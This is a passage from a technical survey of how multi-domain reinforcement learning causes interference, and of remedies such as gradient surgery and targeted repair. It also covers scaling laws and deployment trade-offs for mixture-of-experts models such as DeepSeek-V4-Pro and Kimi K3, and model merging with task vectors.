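Newer work on reinforcement learning offers little support for the broader idea that one well-chosen task can replace a varied mixture. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained one specialist for each of four domains. The best specialist averaged 63.90 across all four, while a model trained on all of them averaged 65.62. The experiment tested familiar domains, so it doesn't settle what happens on new tasks.

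### Reinforcement learning on several domains

In reinforcement learning, each domain has its own data and reward. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, while another model usually has to judge a chat reply. Developers can train on the domains in sequence or mix them in every batch.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, compared the two approaches on mathematics and chat, with two passes through each domain's data. The overall score below also includes tests of instruction following and general knowledge. The last two rows for each model use remedies explained later in this section.

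| Model | Training | Mathematics | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| | Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| | Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| | Mixed, global gradient surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| | Mixed, modular gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| | Chat, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
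| | Mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| | Mixed, global gradient surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| | Mixed, modular gradient surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

On the Qwen model, mathematics scores barely depended on the method, while chat scores varied by more than 12 points. The model that learned mathematics first and chat second scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a chat specialist. Forgetting can't explain this gap, because the model learned chat last. Cai and colleagues attribute it to what they call rigidity, in which training on mathematics makes a model's answers less varied and leaves it fewer alternatives to try when chat training begins. Chat training has the opposite effect, and a model that learned chat first scored only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than a mathematics specialist.

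They therefore recommend teaching the more open-ended domain first, but their own Llama results don't support this as a general rule. Training on chat first left the chat score near zero (one of the chat tests allows negative marks), and the overall score was 6.4 points lower than when mathematics came first.

Ding and colleagues trained a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. In the sequential runs, they trained it on these domains in that order.

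| Training | Mathematics | Code | Questions | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 | 53.96 |
| Four specialists, each on its own domain | 66.84 | 52.67 | 63.31 | 86.24 | 67.27 |
| All four domains mixed | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 | 65.62 |
| In sequence | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 | 64.25 |
| In sequence, then a short return to mathematics | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 | 66.39 |

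The mixed model scored lower than the specialists by 2.0 points on mathematics, 4.1 on code and 1.2 on questions, but 0.7 points higher on writing. Its average was 1.6 points lower, and it stored a quarter as many parameters as the specialists combined. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Positive transfer was often much larger than any of these losses. Training on code alone raised the mathematics score from 43.19 to 59.63, and training on question answering alone raised it to 55.31, but training on writing alone lowered it to 39.78. The gap between specialist and generalist does not measure this benefit, which matters most for a domain with little training data of its own.

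### Forgetting, data mixtures and tuning

Most of the damage in the sequential runs came from training on one domain after another. The mathematics score ended 9.2 points below the specialist's after sequential training, but only 2.0 points below it after mixed training. During sequential training, the score fell from 66.49 to 59.90 while the model trained on question answering, then to 57.66 while it trained on writing. At each stage, Ding and colleagues also kept the checkpoint that did best on the current domain, regardless of any harm to the earlier ones.

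The short return to mathematics brought the score back to 66.04 and did little harm to performance in the other domains. One set of weights can therefore come within a point of four specialists' average, so a shortage of capacity can't explain most of the damage. The result also seems to conflict with the Average Trap's prediction that a network must give up specialist-level skill as its tasks diverge, though four domains may be too few for that limit to matter.

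A poor data mixture is another possible cause. Cai and colleagues tested this by varying the proportions of mathematics and chat data. More mathematics data steadily improved the mathematics score, but even a mixture with 90% mathematics scored lower than training on mathematics alone. Changing the proportions can move a loss in performance from one domain to another, but it didn't remove the loss in this experiment.

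Tuning matters more than many comparisons account for. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat together. Plain mixed training averaged 35.1 out of 100. Adding a small, standard penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the average to 37.0, while their own method for reducing interference reached 37.4. The standard penalty thus achieved most of the apparent gain from their method.

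The same penalty made almost no difference on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with 30 billion total parameters. Plain mixed training raised that model's mathematics and chat scores but lowered its code score from 33.1 to 26.0, so sparse computation alone did not protect the weaker domain. The experiment included no dense model of matching size, so it can't show whether sparsity helped.

### Why aligned gradients can precede damage

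If interference comes from conflicting gradients, then measuring the angle between them should predict it. The 2026 experiments found that it often doesn't.

One reason is that a gradient describes the loss only near the model's current weights. The earlier tasks, with losses w² and (w − 2)², have gradients that agree at w = 3. Suppose that each update moves the weight by 0.4 times the gradient. An update for the first task moves w to 0.6 and cuts that task's loss to 0.36. The two gradients now have opposite signs, so an update for the second task moves w back up to 1.72. This undoes much of the first update and raises the first task's loss to 2.96.

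Lin and colleagues measured interference between mathematics and chat in Qwen3-4B. In each trial they applied one update from mathematics and then one from chat, and measured how much the second update hurt mathematics. The main text reports 16 trials, though the appendix describes 32. In nine of the 16, the two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction, yet some of those nine still showed substantial damage. The angle between the gradients correlated only weakly with the damage. Backtracking, in which the second update raises the probability of words that the first had just lowered, was a better predictor. Its correlation with damage was 0.40, with a wide confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.69. Each update used only two prompts, and the damage test used two more, so some of the mismatch between gradients and damage may be noise.

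Curvature is the other reason. For a change δ in the parameters, the change in an earlier task's loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is that task's gradient and H is its matrix of second derivatives. After thorough training on the earlier task, g is close to zero, so the angle between g and anything else carries little information. The second term can still be large if the new training moves the parameters in a direction to which the earlier task is sensitive.

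Ding and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and question answering, measured across the whole model, stayed nearly at right angles, even though training on question answering made the model worse at mathematics. Within individual layers, the gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others, and these effects cancelled out across the whole model.

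The changes were small and mostly in different places. In each specialist, 77% to 89% of the parameters barely changed. The neurons that changed most in one domain were mostly different from those that changed most in another, with an overlap below 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the neurons most active on mathematics and on question answering overlapped much more, at 0.515. Training on one domain can therefore alter a small number of neurons that another domain relies on, even if training on that other domain barely changed them.

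### Gradient surgery and targeted repair

Gradient surgery edits the gradients before each update. If two tasks' gradients conflict, the method removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A·g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

and likewise for g_B. In the earlier example of a shared weight w and a correction c, the gradients at w = 1, c = 0 were (2, 0) and (−2, −2). Surgery turns them into (1, −1) and (0, −2), which add up to (1, −3). Training moves against the gradient, so w falls and c rises, roughly towards the solution at w = 0, c = 2. The unedited gradients add up to (0, −2), which would raise c and leave w where it is.

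The usual, global version makes one decision for the whole network. Cai and colleagues apply the test separately to each module, such as the attention or feed-forward part of one layer. A conflict in one module then changes only that module's update, and the test can detect conflicts that would cancel out in the network-wide total. The modular version scored 4.5 points higher overall than plain mixed training on the Qwen model and 4.3 points higher on the Llama model. Most of the improvement came from chat, and on the Llama model the global version did almost as well. With instruction following added as a third training domain, the modular version's lead over the global one on Llama grew to 2.3 points.

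Other tests have been less favorable to the method. Lin and colleagues found that modular surgery raised the average on Qwen3-30B-A3B from 43.0 to 45.6. On Qwen3-8B-Base it lowered the average from 35.1 to 32.7, and the code score fell from 21.2 to 8.8. In 2022, Xin and colleagues and Kurin and colleagues each found that simply weighting the tasks did as well as or better than specially designed multitask optimizers. Fernandes and colleagues relied on that finding when they used plain mixing for their translation models.

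Lin and colleagues' method targets backtracking. At each step it gives one domain more weight, finds the words in that domain's answers whose probability the previous update lowered, and discourages the next update from raising those probabilities again. It reached 48.2 on the larger model, the best result in their comparison, but it looks fragile. When the researchers weighted all domains equally but kept the rest of the method, the average on the 8-billion-parameter model dropped to 18.2, below its score of 22.4 before any reinforcement learning.

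Repair after training is a simpler option. The short return to mathematics, for example, needs only some of the original data and a test that shows which domain has suffered. Ding and colleagues also tried a repair with no further training. They identified neurons that were active in both mathematics and question answering, and that question-answering training had changed a lot and moved against the direction of the earlier mathematics training. They reset those neurons to their values from before the question-answering stage. Resetting 1.3% of the network recovered 20% of the lost mathematics accuracy, while resetting a random 1.3% recovered none. Resetting a broader 9.8% of the network, including attention weights, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

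In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) try to prevent the damage during sequential training. After each stage, they record the main directions in which the parameters moved. In later stages, they multiply the part of each update that follows those directions by 1.2 and the part that opposes them by 0.2, and leave the rest unchanged. Their full system beat the strongest alternative by 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 on Qwen3-4B, but it also includes a new reward model for chat, so reduced interference accounts for only part of that gain.

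## Scaling experiments on mixture-of-experts models

The language experiments showed that interference harms larger models less. But a dense model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the computation on every token. An MoE avoids most of that extra computation because it leaves most of its parameters unused on any one token. According to *LatentMoE* (2026), MoEs are now central to many leading open and proprietary language models.

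### The path of one token

Most language models are transformers, which have two parts in each layer. The attention part lets a token collect information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. An MoE usually replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts. Every token still goes through the same attention part.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use a typical modern design. A token reaches the MoE layer as a list of numbers, x. The router holds a list of weights r_i for each expert i, and from these it computes a score:

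s_i = σ(r_i · x)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer selects the k experts with the highest values of s_i + b_i, where b_i is a correction for uneven workloads, and runs only those. It then rescales the selected experts' scores to add up to 1 and uses them to weight the outputs:

g_i = s_i / Σ s_j

y = f_shared(x) + Σ g_i f_i(x)

Both sums cover only the selected experts, and f_i(x) is the output of expert i. The shared expert, f_shared, runs on every token.

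Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, all the corrections are zero, and k is 2. The layer runs the first two experts and gives their outputs weights of 0.57 and 0.43. The other two don't run, so they learn nothing from this token. Without a correction, a router can keep selecting the experts that have already learned the most while the rest stay untrained, which is the collapse that Mittal and colleagues measured. Uneven workloads also waste hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips, and the chips with rarely selected experts sit idle until the others finish.

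After each training step, the training program counts the tokens each expert received. It raises b_i for experts that received too few and lowers it for experts that received too many. If b_3 rises to 0.15, the third expert's total of 0.65 exceeds the second expert's 0.6, so the layer runs the first and third experts. The output weights still come from the uncorrected scores, 0.8 and 0.5, so they become 0.62 and 0.38.

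The models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, use the same kind of correction, along with a very small penalty on uneven routing within a single text. In their first three layers, a fixed formula replaces the learned router and assigns experts by the token's identity, so a given token always goes to the same experts regardless of the surrounding text.

### A scaling law with a term for sparsity

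Sarkar and colleagues trained about 150 MoEs from scratch, with between 104 million and 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. They fitted the loss with

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ G^η) + e

N is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. S is the sparsity, the fraction of parameters not used for a given token, so 1 − S is the active fraction. G measures how finely the feed-forward part is divided, so with G = 4, each expert is a quarter as wide as the dense feed-forward network it replaces.

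| Term | Source of the loss | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| a/N^α | Too few total parameters | a = 8.462, α = 0.105 |
| b/D^β | Too little training data | b = 88.32, β = 0.207 |
| c/(1 − S)^λ | Unused parameters, at any model size | c = 0.183, λ = 0.125 |
| j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ G^η) | Unused parameters, with a smaller effect in large models and with narrow experts | j = 0.712, δ = 0.557, γ = 0.170, η = 0.951 |
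| e | What remains | e = 0.313 |

The formula's typical error was about 0.008 on the largest models, which the researchers had kept out of the fit. Most of the constants are less certain than the predictions, because a change in one can offset a change in another. The data determine only β and η individually. The formula predicts that narrower experts always help, but the measured benefit levelled off at about G = 4.

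With training compute held equal, a sparser model can have more total parameters, which lowers the first term and raises the third and fourth. The first effect was larger throughout the range the researchers tested. At every compute budget, as sparsity rose to about 98%, the best design had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss. According to the fit, the sparsest model within its range is therefore the best. The loss can't keep falling indefinitely as sparsity rises, because the third and fourth terms grow without limit as the active fraction approaches zero.

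In a larger set of experiments, *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained over 670 MoEs and found that loss was lowest, and nearly flat, at 18 to 25 total parameters per active one. This appears to conflict with the results of Sarkar and colleagues, but the two studies varied different things. Wan, Han and colleagues gave every model 288 experts and ran eight of them, plus a shared one, on each token. They changed the ratio of total to active parameters by moving computation between the experts and the rest of the network. In this design the ratio can't go above about 32, and a model close to that limit has almost no computation left for attention. Their optimum therefore describes what share of the network the experts should make up, whereas Sarkar and colleagues also varied the number of experts.

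The best share of computation to give experts also changes with scale. In *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the ratio of expert computation to attention computation while holding the total fixed. The best ratio rose as a power of the compute budget, and rose more slowly in sparser models. A developer who copies the proportions of a small MoE into a large one will therefore tend to give the experts too little computation.

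Existing theory doesn't guarantee any gain from adding experts. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proves a worst-case bound on the error of an MoE trained on n examples. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, it is

error ≤ N_act^(−2p/d) + N_act/n + R/n

where N_act is the number of active parameters, p is the smoothness of the function to be learned, and d is the number of dimensions that the data really occupy. The total number of parameters doesn't appear. The number of experts m enters only through R, the cost of learning where to send each token, which is proportional to k log(em/k), with e here the base of natural logarithms. When six experts run per token, going from 384 experts to 768 raises that factor from about 31 to 35, so the bound gets slightly worse. Another of the theorems does allow added experts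 to reduce the error of the best possible network, if the router can divide up the inputs suitably. Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents the bound as a conservative baseline. If real MoEs do better, the reason must lie in the structure of the data or in how training divides the work.

### How the result depends on what is equal

Four designs, all with G = 4, show how the choice of budget affects the ranking. Their sizes are invented, and the losses come from the fitted formula.

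| Design | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 2 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.913 |
| Sparser, with more storage | 2 billion | 16 billion | 30 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.881 |
| Sparser, with less compute | 1 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.937 |
| Sparser, with more data | 1 billion | 8 billion | 60 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.857 |

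With equal compute and data, the sparser model performs better if it can store twice as many parameters. With equal total parameters and data, it performs worse but takes half as much compute to train. If the developer uses the saved compute to train it on twice as much text, it performs better again, because the data term falls by 0.080 while the two sparsity terms rise by only 0.024.

All four designs are MoEs because the fit is based mostly on models with at least 70% sparsity. The comparisons with dense models in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* and by Xuyang Li and colleagues follow the same pattern.

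The joint dense–MoE law of Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) addresses memory directly, with the numbers of experts, training tokens and active parameters as its inputs. As Sarkar and colleagues summarize the work, adding experts lowers the loss at a fixed amount of computation per token but uses more memory, so the best number of experts depends on the developer's available memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues argue that MoEs can still use memory more efficiently than dense models. The last row of the table shows how this is possible, since the sparser model has the lower loss with the same storage and compute.

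That advantage shrinks as training gets longer. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that for a fixed total number of parameters, the best model becomes less sparse as the training budget grows. The formula of Sarkar and colleagues shows the same pattern, because each additional token reduces the loss by less while the penalty for unused parameters stays the same. A developer with fixed memory and plenty of compute and data should therefore run more of the network on each token.

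Other researchers express the benefit as a single ratio called "efficiency leverage", which is the compute a dense model needs to reach a certain loss divided by the compute an MoE needs. If the ratio is 5, the MoE reaches the same loss with a fifth of the training compute. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a law that relates this ratio to the fraction of experts that run, how finely the experts are divided, and the compute budget. According to Wan and colleagues, it combines the effects of the first two in one measure. Efficiency leverage doesn't count memory, so an MoE can have a high ratio and still not fit on its developer's hardware.

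In these results, an MoE has a clear advantage when training compute is scarce and memory is plentiful. When memory is scarce, the advantage depends on having enough text to train on with the saved compute.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Each of its 61 layers has one shared expert and 384 others, six of which run on each token. Each expert has about 66 million parameters, so the 384 experts per layer add up to about 1.55 trillion, or 97% of the model. Experts make up a much smaller share of the parameters used for each token, about 28 billion including the shared experts. The other 21 billion are mostly in attention and other parts that every token uses.

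DeepSeek-AI trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations for the same text, or 33 times as many.

A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would probably be better than DeepSeek-AI's V4-Pro. The factor of 33 is the ratio of V4-Pro's total parameters to its active ones (1.6 trillion to 49 billion), and doesn't measure quality. It would be the same if all 384 experts in a layer had learned identical weights. In the formula of Sarkar and colleagues, the third term is 0.18 for a dense model and 0.28 at V4-Pro's sparsity of about 97%, and adding data or parameters doesn't remove the difference. Both values are extrapolations, and V4-Pro is about 20 times larger than the largest model used to fit the formula.

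A developer with this compute budget also wouldn't build a dense model of that size. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations would train a dense model with about 284 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. It would need nearly six times V4-Pro's computation per token but less than a fifth of its storage. Training a dense model with 49 billion parameters on all 33 trillion tokens would also use the whole budget. Either model would be a fairer comparison, but DeepSeek-AI compares V4-Pro only with two of its own other MoEs in its tests of pretrained models.

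The estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ is also too low. Wan and colleagues point out that multiplying active parameters by six leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens, which grows with the length of the text. In their first round of experiments, the true figure was between 7 and 17 operations per active parameter. DeepSeek-AI has redesigned attention to reduce this computation, so those figures don't apply to V4-Pro.

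Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Each MoE layer selects 16 of its 896 experts, or 1.8%. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* also list two shared experts. The active share of the whole model is higher, at about 3.7%, because attention and the shared experts always run.

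| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts selected per layer | Total per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 8 of 384 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 6 of 256 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 of 384 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 27 |

In its announcement of K3, Kimi (2026) reports that the model is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. Kimi credits this to the combined effect of a new form of attention, new connections between layers, greater sparsity, and better training methods and data, but gives no separate figure for sparsity. K3 selects a smaller fraction of its experts than K2 does, but a larger fraction of its parameters is active, so it is sparser by only the first of these measures.

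K2's developers based its design on a scaling-law analysis (*Kimi K2*, 2025), which provides somewhat more direct evidence. The analysis found gains from higher sparsity when active parameters were held fixed, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). This agrees with what Sarkar and colleagues found at a fixed compute budget.

### Communication, memory and unstable training

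When researchers compare designs by counting operations, they assume that chips perform operations equally fast in every design. Sarkar and colleagues tested this assumption with measurements on NVIDIA B200 chips. They calculated utilization, the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that goes into useful work on the model. On 512 chips, the sparsest design they considered took 1.7 times as long per operation as the least sparse.

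When the researchers held cluster time equal instead of operations, the best sparsity was no longer at the edge of the range. With 32 chips for five days, the design that was best at equal operations, with 98.5% sparsity, couldn't finish its planned training. A less sparse design had a predicted loss 0.031 lower within the same five days. On larger clusters and over longer periods, the best sparsity stayed between about 91.5% and 96.3%. K3's sparsity is at the top of that range and V4-Pro's is just above it, although their developers use different hardware and software.

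Part of the slowdown comes from moving data between chips. The experts that a token needs are often on other chips, so the system must send the token's numbers there and bring the results back. DeepSeek-AI calculates when this becomes a bottleneck. If a token is a list of h numbers and an expert has width d, running the expert takes 6hd operations and the round trip moves 3h bytes, which is 2d operations per byte. V4-Pro's experts have a width of 3,072, so the system can hide the communication behind the computation as long as the chips perform no more than 6,144 operations in the time the network takes to move one byte. DeepSeek-AI's software for overlapping the two ran general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without the overlap.

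The size of a token's list cancels out of this ratio, but the expert's width doesn't. An expert half as wide does half as much computation for the same amount of communication. Narrow experts reach a lower loss for the same amount of computation, but they are the hardest to keep supplied with data. In simulations by Sarkar and colleagues, designs with G = 8 reached about 8% utilization, compared with 13 to 20% for G = 2. K3's routed experts work on a compressed version of the token, with 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168, which halves the traffic if the chips exchange the compressed version.

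Using many experts also divides the work into small pieces. When a system processes 1,024 tokens together, each of V4-Pro's 384 experts receives 16 of them on average. Chips are most efficient when they load a set of weights once and apply it to many tokens, so loading an expert's weights for only 16 tokens is inefficient. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* lists this fragmentation as one reason sparsity can't increase without limit.

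Sarkar and colleagues also trained four of their designs, the largest with 250 billion total parameters. They compared that model (G = 4) with one about half its size (G = 8). The smaller model had lower loss for much of the training when the two were compared at equal numbers of operations. When they were compared at equal hardware time, the larger model moved ahead much earlier because it kept the chips busier. By the end of training, their losses at equal numbers of operations were too close for the ranking to mean much.

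Memory is a harder constraint for anyone running a finished model. V4-Pro stores its expert weights in four bits each, so they take up about 770 gigabytes. Sarkar and colleagues allow 179 gigabytes per chip, so a user needs at least five chips for the experts alone. A dense model with 49 billion parameters at the same precision would fit on one. At four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need at least eight such chips. Kimi recommends 64 or more, because inference is more efficient when many chips share fast connections.

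Sparsity also saves less memory traffic for a busy service than for a single user. One token needs only six of the 384 experts in a layer. If a service generates 100 tokens at once for different users, and the router spreads them at random, they together need about 79% of the experts. The chips must then read most of the model from memory at every step, although the number of operations stays low.

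Training can also become unstable. DeepSeek-AI reports sudden jumps in the loss while training the V4 models. The jumps consistently came with extreme values in the MoE layers, and routing seemed to make those values worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. Two remedies worked, though the developers don't fully understand why. One limits how large certain values inside the experts can get, and the other selects experts using the network's weights from slightly earlier in training. The second adds about 20% to the running time while it is on, so the developers switched it on only after a jump. For K3, Kimi replaced the gradual correction b_i with a method that sets the balance directly from the distribution of router scores. Extreme sparsity therefore requires extra engineering effort, which the scaling laws don't include.

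### Recall and reasoning

Lower average loss doesn't necessarily mean equal gains on every task. In *Mixture of Parrots* (2025), Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues found that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the model can store a fact in one expert and use it only when a token requires it, while a chain of reasoning depends on how much computation the model does at each step, which adding experts doesn't increase.

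DeepSeek-AI's results for its pretrained models fit this pattern. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as V4-Flash and 3.8 times as many active ones.

| Test | Main ability tested | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall of facts | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric | Recall of facts | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| TriviaQA | Recall of facts | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | 86.9 | 87.5 |
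| DROP | Reasoning about a passage | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| BigCodeBench | Programming | 56.8 | 59.2 |

The two largest gains are in recall. After further training, V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it could use longer chains of thought, but it stayed behind on knowledge. Extra computation at inference can evidently make up for a model's smaller size more easily in reasoning than in recall.

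The comparison can't separate the effects of total and active parameters, since V4-Pro has more of both. Several of the reasoning scores are also close to the top of the scale, as is the score on TriviaQA, the recall test with the smallest gain, so they had little room to improve. Training matters too, since V4-Flash beats the older DeepSeek-V3.2 on both of the harder recall tests with less than half of V3.2's total parameters.

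*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence on knowledge. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. On Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, an MoE with about 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, the probe's error was 0.044. Based on dense models in the same family, the expected error is 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion, so on this test the MoE behaved like a dense model somewhat smaller than its total size. A second MoE in the family gave a similar result, but the test covers only how well a probe can detect truth.

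These results suggest that extra experts help most when new tasks require new facts, such as the vocabulary of another language or the details of a programming library. They may help less when new tasks require more steps of reasoning. None of the scaling laws in this section has a variable for the number of tasks, so they can't show whether the advantage of MoEs grows with that number. The formula of Longpre and colleagues includes the number of languages, but it doesn't distinguish active parameters from inactive ones.

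### Sparse computation with joint training

Sarkar et al. and Wan et al. varied how much of the network runs on each token but always trained its parts together. Their results therefore favour sparse computation, but they can't show that separate training would work as well.

There are two reasons to expect joint and separate training to give different results. In joint training, the experts and the router adapt to each other at every step, and all the experts adapt to the same attention layers. Separately trained experts have to work with a router added later, or with attention layers that another team has changed. Load balancing also works against dividing experts by task, because it pushes the router to spread tokens over all the experts, whereas a developer who trains a separate code expert wants the router to send code to it. Interpretability studies can examine what the experts in jointly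 trained models represent.

DeepSeek-AI trains specialists separately at a later stage, but then distils them into one model. That step doesn't depend on the model being sparse.

Sparsity can work badly when experts are trained separately. Morrison and colleagues joined five such experts into one system, and its score fell sharply when it ran only two of them. V4-Pro runs only six of its 384 experts, but its router trained alongside them for most of 33 trillion tokens.

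## Experiments that combine separately trained weights into one model

Averaging the weights of several specialist models adds no compute at inference, but the specialists must all share one set of parameters. Keeping parts of each specialist separate and using a router to choose among them avoids this, but the network grows with every specialist added.

### Task vectors

A task vector is the change that specialist training makes to a model's weights. If the base model has weights θ₀ and specialist i has weights θ_i, the task vector is

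v_i = θ_i − θ₀

Two simple methods add the task vectors of k specialists back to the base:

averaging: θ = θ₀ + (1/k) Σ v_i

task arithmetic: θ = θ₀ + λ Σ v_i

The developer chooses the scale λ. Averaging the task vectors gives the same network as averaging the specialists' weights. With task arithmetic, the developer can also subtract a task vector to weaken an ability.

Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the base model. Mathematics training raises it to 1.4 and code training lowers it to 0.8, so the entries in the two task vectors are +0.4 and −0.2. Averaging the two trained weights gives 1.1, and task arithmetic with λ = 1 gives 1.2, so both methods produce a value that neither specialist learned.

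TIES and DARE are designed to reduce such conflicts before the vectors are added. TIES (Yadav et al., 2023) sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. Then, for each weight, it finds whether the upward or downward changes have the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, it sets the weight to 1.4, which suits mathematics and discards the change from code. DARE (Yu et al., 2024) randomly sets a fraction p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, so the expected change stays the same. If p is 0.9, two specialists both keep their changes to a given weight only 1% of the time, so conflicts are rare, but each surviving change is ten times as large.

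### Why specialists need a common starting model

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Networks that start from different random weights therefore tend to put similar features in different positions. Averaging their weights might combine a neuron that detects French verbs with one that detects Python indentation. Specialists that start from the same trained model mostly keep its arrangement, so averaging their weights mostly combines neurons that detect similar features.

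Specialists trained from the same starting model can still diverge too much for averaging to work. Morrison and colleagues tried plain averaging on their mathematics, code, tool-use and safety specialists. When the specialists had only gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the averaged model scored 36.9 overall, compared with 31.3 for the starting model. When some of the specialists had also gone through mid-training, a further round of pretraining on large amounts of text from their domain, the averaged model scored 6.5 overall and less than 1 on both mathematics and code.

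Researchers test whether two models are close enough to merge by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring the loss along the way. If the loss doesn't rise, the models are linearly connected. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on pairs of specialists from different tasks in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*. The pairs looked connected when the test data mixed both tasks, but choosing the right specialist for each input still gave a lower loss than merging the two. So merging can lose some of what the specialists learned even when they are linearly connected.

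### A scaling law for merging

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how loss changes with the number of specialists merged. They used seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and trained nine specialists at each size, five in branches of mathematics and one each in physics, chemistry, biology and code. Nine specialists form 511 possible groups, counting groups of one. They merged every group for the smaller models and a sample of groups for models above 8 billion parameters. They produced 10,866 merged models using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and tested them on 30 million tokens of new text per domain.

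For each method, the average loss over groups of k specialists followed

L = L* + B/N^β + (A/N^γ)/(k + b)

N is the number of parameters in the base model. The first two terms add up to the floor, which is the predicted loss with an unlimited number of specialists. The last term is the tail, which shrinks as the number of specialists, k, grows. For biology at 32 billion parameters, the fit for plain averaging gives a floor of 0.81 and a tail of about 0.16/k. The predicted loss is 0.97 with one specialist, 0.84 with five and 0.83 with nine.

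The 1/k comes from averaging. Imagine an unlimited supply of specialists whose task vectors have the mean μ. Merging k of them, chosen at random, gives

θ = θ₀ + μ + ε

where ε is the difference between the average of those k task vectors and μ. If V is the covariance matrix of a single task vector, which describes how widely the specialists differ, then the covariance of ε is V/k, because averaging k independent quantities divides their variance by k. When ε is small, the loss is approximately

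L(θ₀ + μ) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

where g and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives at θ₀ + μ. Over many random choices of specialists, ε averages to zero and the middle term disappears. The last term averages to ½ tr(HV)/k. The trace, tr(HV), is large when specialists differ in directions where the loss rises steeply.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of w², and each specialist independently sets w to 1 or −1 with equal probability. One specialist has a loss of 1. Averaging the weights of two specialists gives 0 half the time and 1 or −1 otherwise, so the expected loss is 1/2. With four specialists, it is 1/4.

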